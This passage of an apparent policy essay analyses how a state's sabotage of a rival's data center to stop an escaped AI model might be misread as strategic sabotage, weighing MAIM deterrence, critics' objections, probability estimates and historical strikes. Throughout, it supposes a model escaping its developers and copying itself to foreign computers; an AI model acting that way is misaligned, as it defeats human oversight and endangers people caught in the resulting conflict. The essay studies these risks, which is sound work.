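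Whether B retaliates also depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. Let R be how much more B loses by retaliating than by waiting if A was sincere, and let W be how much more B loses by waiting than by retaliating if A was a saboteur. If p is the probability of an emergency, the expected loss is pR from retaliating and (1 − p)W from waiting, so B does better to retaliate whenever p is below W/(W + R).

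If the two mistakes are equally harmful, B's threshold for waiting is 50%, so it retaliates at 12% and, narrowly, at 47%. If wrongly retaliating is four times as harmful as wrongly waiting, the threshold falls to 20%, so A's statement alone wouldn't stop B from retaliating but the strong evidence would. If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9%, and B waits even before A makes a statement. But if wrongly waiting is three times as harmful as wrongly retaliating, the threshold is 75%, and B retaliates despite the strong evidence.

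The formula applies only if B gains something by retaliating promptly against a real saboteur. If prompt retaliation would only start a nuclear war, W is zero or negative, and B should wait even if it is sure A is a saboteur.

### B's worst case

Waiting would be most dangerous for B if the outage were the start of a wider attack. B has reason to fear one because the same computers may serve both its economy and its armed forces. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, a company often compared to Google. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Russians struggling to send emails, make payments and navigate the streets. Two of the sites handled both AI and everyday cloud services.

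Suppose B's largest data center also runs payment systems, military logistics and some of the software that analyzes satellite pictures. When A disables it to stop one model, shops can't take cards, supply officers lose track of fuel, and B's analysts can no longer watch A's bases properly. An enemy preparing to invade B or strike its missiles would want all of these effects, even if A meant only to stop the model.

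B's commanders would also wonder what other systems A had compromised. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's cyberattacks had already compromised it. After discovering one successful attack, B could hardly be confident about its air defenses or its communications with its submarines. Its leaders might conclude that they would have fewer ways to respond if they waited.

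For a well-prepared nuclear power, this fear is probably exaggerated. Delaney argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and intervened, partly because states can keep nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks. Such a state could lose its biggest data center and still be able to retaliate a week later, so it would have time to investigate first. But Rendall and colleagues point out that worries about a first strike can make states quick to use force even when the worries are unjustified. And a state with no nuclear weapons, or one whose armed forces depended heavily on the lost computers, might be right to think that it had very little time.

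## Does threatening sabotage make a mistaken war more likely?

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), A and B would each expect the other to sabotage any bid for dominance. Critics think this expectation could start a war that nobody wanted. A could attack because it wrongly believes B has crossed a red line. Or A could make a limited attack for a good reason, and B could mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate. An emergency takedown could go wrong in either way, since A may wrongly believe an AI has escaped and B may misread A's reason for attacking.

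Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics in September 2025, mainly by arguing that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. This argument has some force, but it works better against some objections than others.

### A hair trigger

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in March 2025 that a government would have no clear moment at which to attack. AI research advances in small steps rather than in one definite event like a missile launch, so A might not know which step was the last safe one. Mazarr has since restated the objection, quoting the original essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Each side would study the other almost to the point of paranoia and be tempted to strike early in case the last safe step had already passed.

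The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would work. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat gives a state developing it a reason to hurry. A state that gives up its program under threat loses about as much as if a rival had destroyed it.

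Both complaints can be true, even though a threat nobody believes seems unlikely to make two countries quick to attack each other. A threat can be too weak to stop B and still strong enough to frighten it. B might expect A to attack, fail to destroy the program and attack again. The number of targets matters less for an emergency takedown than for deterrence, because A might need to disable only one data center to stop one model, provided no copies have spread.

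Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and premature attacks raise the odds of conflict, but they deny that the problem is unique to MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states would still fear a rival's superintelligence, and some would still use force. Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive." They consider it self-defense against a rival's coercive bid for total dominance.

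Even if no government in the same race had adopted a policy of sabotage, A would still fear B's lead and have poor intelligence about it, and A's cyber command would still have prepared attacks. All of this comes from the race, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right in their main answer that dropping MAIM wouldn't make it go away.

Other dangers do depend on the policy. Once A has promised to respond to an intelligence recursion, its leaders will find it harder to do nothing when their agencies report one. They will argue about whether to carry out the plan, when they might otherwise have asked for better information. B knows this, so it has another reason to conceal its work. MAIM might still be worth these dangers if it also restrains B and leads to inspections, but the critics are right to attribute them to MAIM rather than to the race.

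Mazarr now expects the AI race to be less sudden than MAIM assumes. Superintelligence would arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer anyone absolute dominance. An intelligence recursion could prove this forecast wrong. Mazarr also expects gradual progress to produce a long chain of incidents, some of them loss-of-control events in which models spontaneously cause harm. If Mazarr is right, governments would have less reason to fear a sudden disarming strike, but more occasions to carry out an emergency takedown or to pass sabotage off as one.

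### False alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things for outsiders to count but may be poor guides to AI progress. In his example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sees the stockpiling, wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead in AI, and activates its plans to sabotage a project that doesn't exist.

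A state could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real leap, because better algorithms can produce one without a conspicuous new building. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent much less on its R1 model than American companies spent on their frontier models, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. An intelligence agency counting chips would have had little warning.

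Arnold adds that a lab could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals understood what had happened. At least a dozen American labs work on frontier models, many of them at several sites. The spying itself could cause trouble. An agent with enough access to judge B's progress could also steal B's research, so B has no reason to tolerate the spying as harmless monitoring.

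Under enough pressure, these uncertainties could make fears of attack escalate between two rivals, A and B, even if neither is close to superintelligence. A reasons that B will attack if B thinks A is close, so A had better attack first. B can reason the same way and knows that A can too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states toward inspections, which would make false alarms rarer. The threat would then reduce mistaken attacks overall only if it improves A's information enough to outweigh A's greater readiness to attack.

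Suppose, for illustration, that in any given year there is a 2% chance that B starts a dangerous project. A's agencies would detect a real project 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. A then gets a real alarm in 1.8% of years and a false alarm in 9.8%, so about five alarms in six are false. The chance of a mistaken attack in a given year depends on how often A's leaders act on an alarm:

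| | Alarms that lead to an attack | False alarm rate | Yearly chance of a mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announced threat | 5% | 10% | about 0.5% |
| Threat without inspections | 30% | 10% | about 2.9% |
| Threat with inspections | 30% | 1% | about 0.3% |

In this example, the threat makes A's leaders six times as likely to attack after an alarm, so inspections have to cut false alarms to a sixth just to keep the risk of a mistaken war from rising. Deterring B doesn't solve this problem, because it makes real projects rarer but not false alarms. If deterrence cut the yearly chance of a real project to 0.5%, about 96% of alarms would be false.

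If states accept inspections only under the threat of sabotage, A would be ready to attack for some time before it had good information, so the risk of a mistaken attack would probably rise before it fell.

The threat could also make A's information worse. Arnold points out that a state may spread disinformation understating its progress to avoid sabotage. For an emergency takedown, the more serious problem is that B may hide a model's escape for the same reason. Suppose B's engineers discover that a model has copied itself to computers abroad. They would like A's help finding the copies, but B's ministers know that A has threatened to attack dangerous AI projects and may decide to say nothing. A then learns about the escape later, from a spy, when stopping the model may take much more force.

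### Seven conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and concludes that MAIM falls short on several. The list draws on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence between states.

| Condition | Abecassis's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't reach its goal without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because general progress also improves the abilities that a recursion needs |
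| Others can monitor the line | Poor, since a recursion might move too fast and looks much like permitted work |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Poor, since AI gradually takes over research and no single step stands out |
| The state making the threat is able to carry it out | Doubtful, because sabotage probably delays a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, though gradual escalation may help |
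| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful if the prize is world dominance and the cost is a delay |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since extreme stakes could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

Abecassis gives the most weight to the red line. A model built to excel at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

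Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threat needn't be precise to restrain people. They compare red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable," which are deliberately vague but still constrain behavior. They add that even if drawing the line at a recursion turned out to be too late, the inspections that MAIM recommends could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety.

In the legal comparison, two companies that disagree about a "reasonable" delay can go to court, and both normally accept the ruling, but no court has that authority over A and B. A would interpret its own red line, decide that B had crossed it and carry out the penalty, all on evidence that B hadn't seen. A vague red line may well make B more cautious before an attack, but afterward it makes it harder for B to tell whether A applied a rule or made one up.

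Abecassis also argues that the case for inspections is circular. A threatens an attack to make B admit inspectors, but without inspectors A can't tell when B has crossed the red line that would trigger the attack. A could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as B's ordinary industry, though Abecassis regards that as a kind of blackmail that states have reason to resist. The case isn't entirely circular, because spies can give A some information to start with, and Hendrycks and Khoja would have the two sides refine their red lines in talks. But the objection does show why the early period is so dangerous, since A has to make its threat believable when it is least able to tell whether carrying it out would be justified.

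The evidence on whether sabotage would stop a program is thin but favors Abecassis. Developers watch training closely, and after most kinds of interference they could go back to an earlier version and continue, so B might lose only weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would still be useful if B pressed on, because B would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. That achieves much less than deterring B altogether, and it implies repeated attacks, each of which B might misread.

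### Who retaliates?

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney check MAIM against seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch unmistakably crosses a line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who did it. The victim's own weapons would very probably survive and reach their targets. It is also very hard to lose control of the weapons, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and they are unsure whether it has the other three features.

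The most important difference for A and B is that threats could deter the sabotage itself. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to show that vague red lines can work. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they pose a problem for MAIM. If a vague American threat has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also keep them from attacking American data centers.

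Hendrycks and Khoja object that such comparisons judge MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation." This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a deterrent must resemble the nuclear one, but it does little to address the worry about war. B could still retaliate, and it would have good reason to consider doing so after a foreign state disabled its largest data center.

Wildeford's article describes how a state that rejected MAIM might commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, harden its data centers and make its progress hard to judge from outside. Wildeford calls this risky, though not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM. If A announced MAIM and B responded this way, an emergency takedown would be especially dangerous, because A would be more willing to attack on poor information and B would be more ready to treat any attack as war.

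### Can an anonymous attack carry a message?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line, and that MAIM works without attribution. Each claim is plausible separately, but the two are hard to reconcile. An early attack can be a clear warning if everyone knows who carried it out. B may also hesitate to begin a project that somebody will probably sabotage, even if it doesn't know who. But to learn from an attack that it has crossed a line, B has to know that it was an attack, who carried it out and what they objected to.

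Suppose B's largest data center goes down while B is training a huge new model, testing automated research and unknowingly hosting an escaped model. If B finds no intruder, it may blame a fault. If it finds signs of an attack but can't trace them, it may suspect A, another state or a criminal group. Even if it suspects A, it doesn't know whether A objected to the training run, the automated research or the escape. If A was really acting to stop an emergency, it would most want B to learn about the escape, which is what B knows least about.

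Repeated attacks could show B which activity the attacker objects to. Suppose B runs automated research during a third of the year and suffers one unexplained outage while doing so. That could easily be a coincidence, since an outage at a random time would have a one in three chance of falling in those periods. If B suffers three separate outages and all of them fall in those periods, the chance of that happening at random is one in 27, or about 4%, and B's engineers should suspect that someone is targeting automated research. They still wouldn't know whether the attacker feared an AI escape or a Chinese or American lead. And an emergency takedown usually happens only once, so B wouldn't have a pattern to study.

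Delaney makes the best case that escalation can send a message. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage rather than nuclear attacks on American power plants, which would show where its limits were and leave time for negotiation. This could work if China also spoke to Washington, publicly or privately. But then the explanation would come from the conversation rather than the escalation, and China would have given up its anonymity.

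RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents somewhat supports this doubt about anonymous messages. Smith and colleagues report that proper attribution emerged as a "key analytical need" for shaping international responses. The players, like B, were responding to an attack. MAIM may deter without attribution, but when deterrence fails, B can't tell from an unattributed attack why it happened.

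### Would states actually strike?

All these objections assume that governments would sometimes carry out the threat. Nobody has data on this, since no state is known to have attacked another's data center to stop an AI system from becoming too powerful. Researchers have tried to estimate how likely this is by analyzing incentives, running games and giving their own probabilities.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework for judging when states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and applied it to three scenarios. They analyzed political incentives without counting past wars or running experiments. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but war seemed more likely if a state was trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly than if it was trying to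 prevent a rival's.

RAND's version of the study has a different title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors the framework depends on: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to favor whoever builds it first for a long time.

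If this is right, the most likely attacker in Burdette and Demelash's analysis is a leader that already has AGI, and its target is a follower that is about to get it. The usual account of MAIM instead emphasizes a state that is falling behind and sabotages the leader. A leader attacking a follower could easily say that the follower was careless and that its model was about to escape. This might even be true, since a country racing to catch up may well take more risks. But B, the follower, would still find the statement hard to believe.

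The framework also creates a problem for MAIM that its defenders haven't fully answered. MAIM works best when leaders on both sides understand that superintelligence could decide everything, because only then will they make the threat and believe it. But Burdette and Demelash associate those beliefs with the highest risk of attack. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to use force, yet keeping them uninformed seems crazy. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that security officials are already learning about the stakes, with or without MAIM, and that it is better to give them a plan. That may be true, but a government can take the stakes seriously without adopting a policy of attacking over them.

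Tabletop exercises are somewhat more reassuring. Abecassis reports on two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and AI companies. Players representing the United States and China have commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, which led to a fairly stable situation where both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a session, and warns that the sample is limited. Players also know that nobody will die if they guess wrong, so the games are better evidence of which options people think of than of how often governments would choose them.

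*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of game theory models to work out likely strategies and payoffs. The final version adds risks that build up over time and affect everybody, such as misuse and misalignment. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. So leaders who might sabotage each other when they think only about who wins might cooperate if they also consider the danger they share. The model can't show whether real leaders take that shared danger into account.

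### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has put numbers on MAIM, using China as the state that attacks and the United States as the leader in AI. They are personal estimates, based on a review of the arguments for and against each step:

- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- 60% that, if China expected this, its attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months.
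- 60% that, if both of those things happened, the United States would back down and not risk a world war.

Delaney multiplies them:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252, or about 25%

Delaney's figures give about a 25% chance that events follow MAIM's predictions all the way to American restraint. An attack is more likely, because the chance that China both fears the outcome and attacks effectively is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. The chance that it does so and the United States doesn't back down is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 17%. Not all of that 17% would be war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected buildings. But it includes the cases that critics of MAIM fear most, and it isn't much smaller than the 25% chance that MAIM works.

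Small changes in the estimates also change the result considerably. If each estimate were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be about 39%. Delaney gives good reasons for uncertainty at every step. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not foresee the danger. China might also expect to catch up quickly and see no need to attack. But hostilities over Taiwan would make an attack on American data centers seem less outlandish than in peacetime.

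Delaney's 42% and Burdette and Demelash's "low" probability of war measure different things. Delaney counts cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage as well as missile strikes, and a cyberattack that delayed American work by six months would count even if nobody fired a shot. Together, the two estimates suggest that limited sabotage is quite plausible and war much less so, but they give little indication of how often sabotage would lead to war by mistake.

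### Stokes on striking data centers

Until August 2026, this was mainly a debate about a theory. That month, in the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes argued that the US government should in some circumstances consider military strikes on the data centers behind a Chinese AGI project, even before the AGI exists. The report also urged the government to rehearse an intervention against such a project.

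Stokes called strikes the most dangerous choice and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. His report also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI. It suggests preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would narrow the gap without disabling anything.

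Parts of the report weaken the case for a strike. It argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. It also warns that AGI's arrival might be "neither discrete nor observable." If so, a president could be asked to risk war to prevent an advantage that might not follow, even though nobody could date AGI's arrival. Preparing early, as Stokes recommends, may be better than improvising, but rehearsing a strike doesn't make that arrival easier to observe.

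An attack to stop China from developing AGI would be strategic sabotage by the definitions used for A and B. The report treats loss of control separately, and a strike made for that reason might be an emergency takedown. Chinese officials would have trouble telling the two apart, since the same agencies would choose targets for both from the same list.

The Chinese response shows how threatening sabotage could provoke threats in return. 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, describes a reply by Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Hu wrote that China should treat a military attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. He said it should strike American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and extend its retaliation to the American homeland. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal.

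Hu is a commentator and no longer edits the paper, so this isn't Chinese policy. He said that he didn't want war and that only the certainty of terrible consequences would prevent one. MAIM's supporters also hope that a frightening threat will never have to be carried out. But Hu's proposal makes no exceptions based on the attacker's motive. If China adopted it, it would respond the same way to an American missile that stopped an escaped model as to one that stopped a successful research program.

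### Acting on a bad report

The closest real case to a mistaken attack of this kind is the false report of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship, which CNN revealed in 2026. An error in one AI-written document led American forces to prepare to intercept a nuclear-armed rival's ship.

Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly cite this case to support their view. The United States had no policy of sabotaging AI projects, so such a policy could not have caused it. Governments already act on bad intelligence and would continue to do so without MAIM.

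But it also supports the critics. Officials know what to do about a ship that may be carrying weapons parts, because intercepting suspicious ships is a familiar operation. They have no such routine for a data center that may contain an escaped model. A policy of sabotage would give them one, with targets and prepared attacks, which would make it easier to act on a false report.

The mistake would also be harder to discover. Sailors who board a ship can look in the hold and leave if they find no weapons parts. A can't look inside B's data center before disabling it, unless B has agreed to inspections. If nobody finds an escaped model afterward, A may say that the takedown worked or that B has hidden the evidence, so people could still believe the false report after the attack.

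One case doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does make it hard to argue that a report containing a basic mistake would never reach the people who move ships and aircraft. The possible error rate matters more under MAIM because, as the false-alarm calculation above shows, mistaken attacks multiply quickly when leaders act on a larger share of the warnings they get.

### How the threat changes B's reading

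Suppose A has announced for years that it would sabotage any bid for dominance, and now has a sincere reason for a takedown. In the earlier example, B began by giving A a 1% chance of an emergency takedown and a 9% chance of strategic sabotage, so after tracing the outage to A, B put the chance that A was sincere at 10%. If A's announcements double the chance of sabotage to 18%, that estimate falls to about 5%. Evidence that is eight times as likely if A is sincere would then raise it to about 31%, instead of 47%.

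The announcement makes A's explanation less believable because B already has another one, which is that A attacked B's systems to hold B back, as it had said it would. A would need to show that B hadn't crossed the announced red line, or that A had acted for some further reason, and most of the evidence would be in B's own damaged systems.

Yet B might be less likely to go to war. If it has lived through a few limited attacks, it knows that an outage isn't always the start of an invasion, so it has less to fear from waiting. If B used to think that wrongly waiting and wrongly retaliating were equally harmful, it would have waited only when it thought A was more likely sincere than not. If that experience makes wrongly retaliating seem four times as harmful as wrongly waiting, B waits whenever it thinks the chance that A was sincere is above 20%. It would then hold back at 31%, although it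 would previously have retaliated at 47%, so it would be less dangerous to A despite trusting A less.

The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes give this possibility a little support, since players kept sabotaging each other without the situation getting out of control. But if B has come to see outages as routine harassment, then in an emergency it may repair the center, switch everything back on and ignore A's warning that copies of the model have escaped.

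The calming effect of familiarity would probably also be limited to cyberattacks. Delaney notes that states already treat these as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. B would also lose the calming effect if it promised in advance to treat any attack as war, as Hu recommends, because it would give up the time in which it might have learned why A acted. Two RAND proposals, one by Mazarr and the other by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely on resilience and restraint instead of threats. Without such an alternative, a government that expects to need an emergency takedown someday has a reason to be careful about threatening sabotage, because its rival will remember the threat when the government explains the takedown.

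## How have past strikes and takedowns been read?

As far as anyone knows, no state has disabled another's computers to stop an out-of-control AI system. If one did this to B, B's officials would probably look to past cases in which a government destroyed or took over foreign property and said it was averting a danger. Some of those acts drew no protest, while others led to condemnation, retaliation or war.

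### The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran onto a reef off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The owners hired Dutch experts, who insisted they could save the ship. A British navy minister reportedly said at first that there was "no question" of deliberately destroying the ship, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Ships that Changed the Law*. But the salvors couldn't refloat the tanker, the cleanup ran into trouble, and the hull began to break up. Ten days after the grounding, British aircraft started bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

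Britain gave no legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No government protested, and in 1969 states agreed on a convention about intervening at sea in such cases.

Some accounts call the bombing a success, but Griggs, in *Extending the Frontiers of Liability*, writes that the government wrongly believed it would prevent pollution, and that the British and French coasts suffered. Since the bombing may not have worked, other governments must have accepted Britain's motive for some reason besides the result. Anyone could see the oil, Britain had spent ten days publicly trying to avoid the bombing, and it gained no advantage over Liberia by destroying a broken ship.

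A would have none of this in its favor, and B's data center is worth far more to B than a wreck was to Liberia.

### The Emotet takedown

Emotet was a network of infected computers that its operators rented to other criminals, who used it to steal data and hold it for ransom. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of the several hundred servers that ran it. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the countries as the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The police shut the network down from the inside and redirected victims' machines to servers they controlled.

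Technically, the Emotet takedown is the closest case to an emergency AI takedown, because the danger was software running on computers in many countries. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* mentions FBI agents gaining access to servers overseas. Victims' machines were all over the world, so some must have been in countries that took no part. The operation was still seen as ordinary police work.

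The police announced the Emotet takedown the same week and named the agencies involved. They passed information to national computer emergency teams so that victims could clean their machines, and the Dutch police let people check whether Emotet had stolen their passwords. No government wanted to defend Emotet, and none lost a strategic asset when the police shut it down.

Emotet was back by November 2021, so this takedown wasn't permanent either. If A had to act again ten months after disabling B's center, B would probably suspect a campaign against its AI program. Nobody suspected the police of anything similar, because people expect them to keep pursuing criminals.

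### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, the unfinished Iraqi reactor that Yudkowsky later cited as a precedent for striking data centers. Israel admitted the attack and called it self-defense, saying Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. It also said it had struck before the reactor held live fuel to avoid spreading radioactive material over Baghdad, and on a Sunday because it expected the foreign workers to be away. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

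Israel hit one Iraqi site, once, and explained why. An attacker could hardly do much more to look restrained. The UN Security Council still "strongly" condemned the raid in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, calling it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and finding Iraq entitled to redress. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members voted for the resolution, including the United States, Israel's closest ally.

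The resolution relied heavily on inspections. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which testified that they had been satisfactory. Israel had not joined the treaty. The Council therefore treated the raid as an attack on the inspection system as well as on Iraq. If B admits inspectors and they find nothing wrong, A will have a very hard time persuading anyone else that B's model has escaped, even if it has.

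Prime Minister Menachem Begin also hurt Israel's case by then announcing that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, which turned a response to one emergency into a standing policy.

Opinion changed later, at least in Washington. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret Iraqi weapons program, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for the 1981 raid. But the discovery doesn't settle whether Israel had been right, because some historians think the raid pushed Iraq into building the secret program.

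### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and researchers have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility, so Iran never had a public statement of motive to weigh.

Iran's centrifuges failed for months, apparently without its engineers knowing they were under attack. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems with some centrifuges and blamed Iran's enemies, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In the following years Iran built up its own hacking capability, and American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with attacking American banks.

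Stuxnet killed nobody and probably did less physical damage than an air raid would have, but it still didn't look friendly. It also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz, which is how outsiders found it. If A covertly disabled a model and explained itself only after B had found the intruder, the explanation would look like an excuse.

### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists. It called the attack preemptive and said Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and told the Security Council it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel.

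Outsiders had more reason to worry than in 1981. Iran held over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level well above what ordinary power reactors need. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the first strikes.

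Governments split mostly along existing lines. The G7 democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the attacks. An inspection report critical of Iran seems to have made it easier for the attackers' allies to accept their case, but it did not change Iran's response. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the conflict, and on 23 June it attacked an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed the next day, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

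The Americans tried to show that their part was limited. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change, but President Trump raised the idea on social media the same day. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and started a much larger war.

Hegseth may still have been sincere in June, since plans change, but an Iranian official who had trusted the limits would have been caught off guard. A government that wants to be seen as a rescuer would be wise to avoid Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

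### Data centers as wartime targets

In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) describes that war's air strikes on data centers as probably the first deliberate ones. At the start of March, Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to the company's account in Fortune (2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

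Iranian media said the purpose of the attacks on Amazon's data centers was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds no public evidence that any military was using these sites, and adds that the American military generally has to keep its cloud data inside the United States or on its own bases. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, instead interprets the attacks as an attempt to restore deterrence by making America's Gulf allies suffer.

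The stated reason was odd in itself because, as Just Security points out, the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to establish that a site is a military target before striking it, and to presume it is civilian if in doubt. A government that bombed B's center to find out whether a model had escaped would make a similar mistake.

According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. Iranian news agencies soon responded by publishing a list of dozens of sites in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure." In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

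In September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its Emirati data zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers' data was permanently lost. In A's case, a missile could destroy the records that would show whether B's model had escaped, and those records would be A's best defense.

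These attacks have also changed what B will assume. Before 2026, an analyst in B's government would have found very few examples of states bombing data centers. Now there are the Gulf sites, the reported strikes on Tehran and the Ukrainian attacks on Yandex in Russia, all of them acts of war.

### Pleading necessity

After a takedown, A's lawyers would have to say something, and a legal plea is a public statement of motive. The gentlest plea is necessity, by which a state admits that it broke an obligation but says that it had no other way to protect something essential. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility:

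- The act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- It did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it wronged, or of the international community.
- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
- The state making the plea did not contribute to the situation.

The interest can belong to the whole international community, which suits a danger to everyone, and the plea doesn't accuse the other state of anything. A could say that B had done nothing wrong and had simply lost control of a model. Still, B would have an answer on most points:

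| Condition | A's argument | B's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril | The model had escaped and was copying itself | A feared an escape but never established one |
| Only way | B denied the escape and refused help | A never showed B its evidence |
| No serious harm to B's essential interests | The outage lasted ten days | The center also ran payments and military logistics |
| No contribution | A had nothing to do with the model | A's threats of sabotage gave B a reason to hide the problem |

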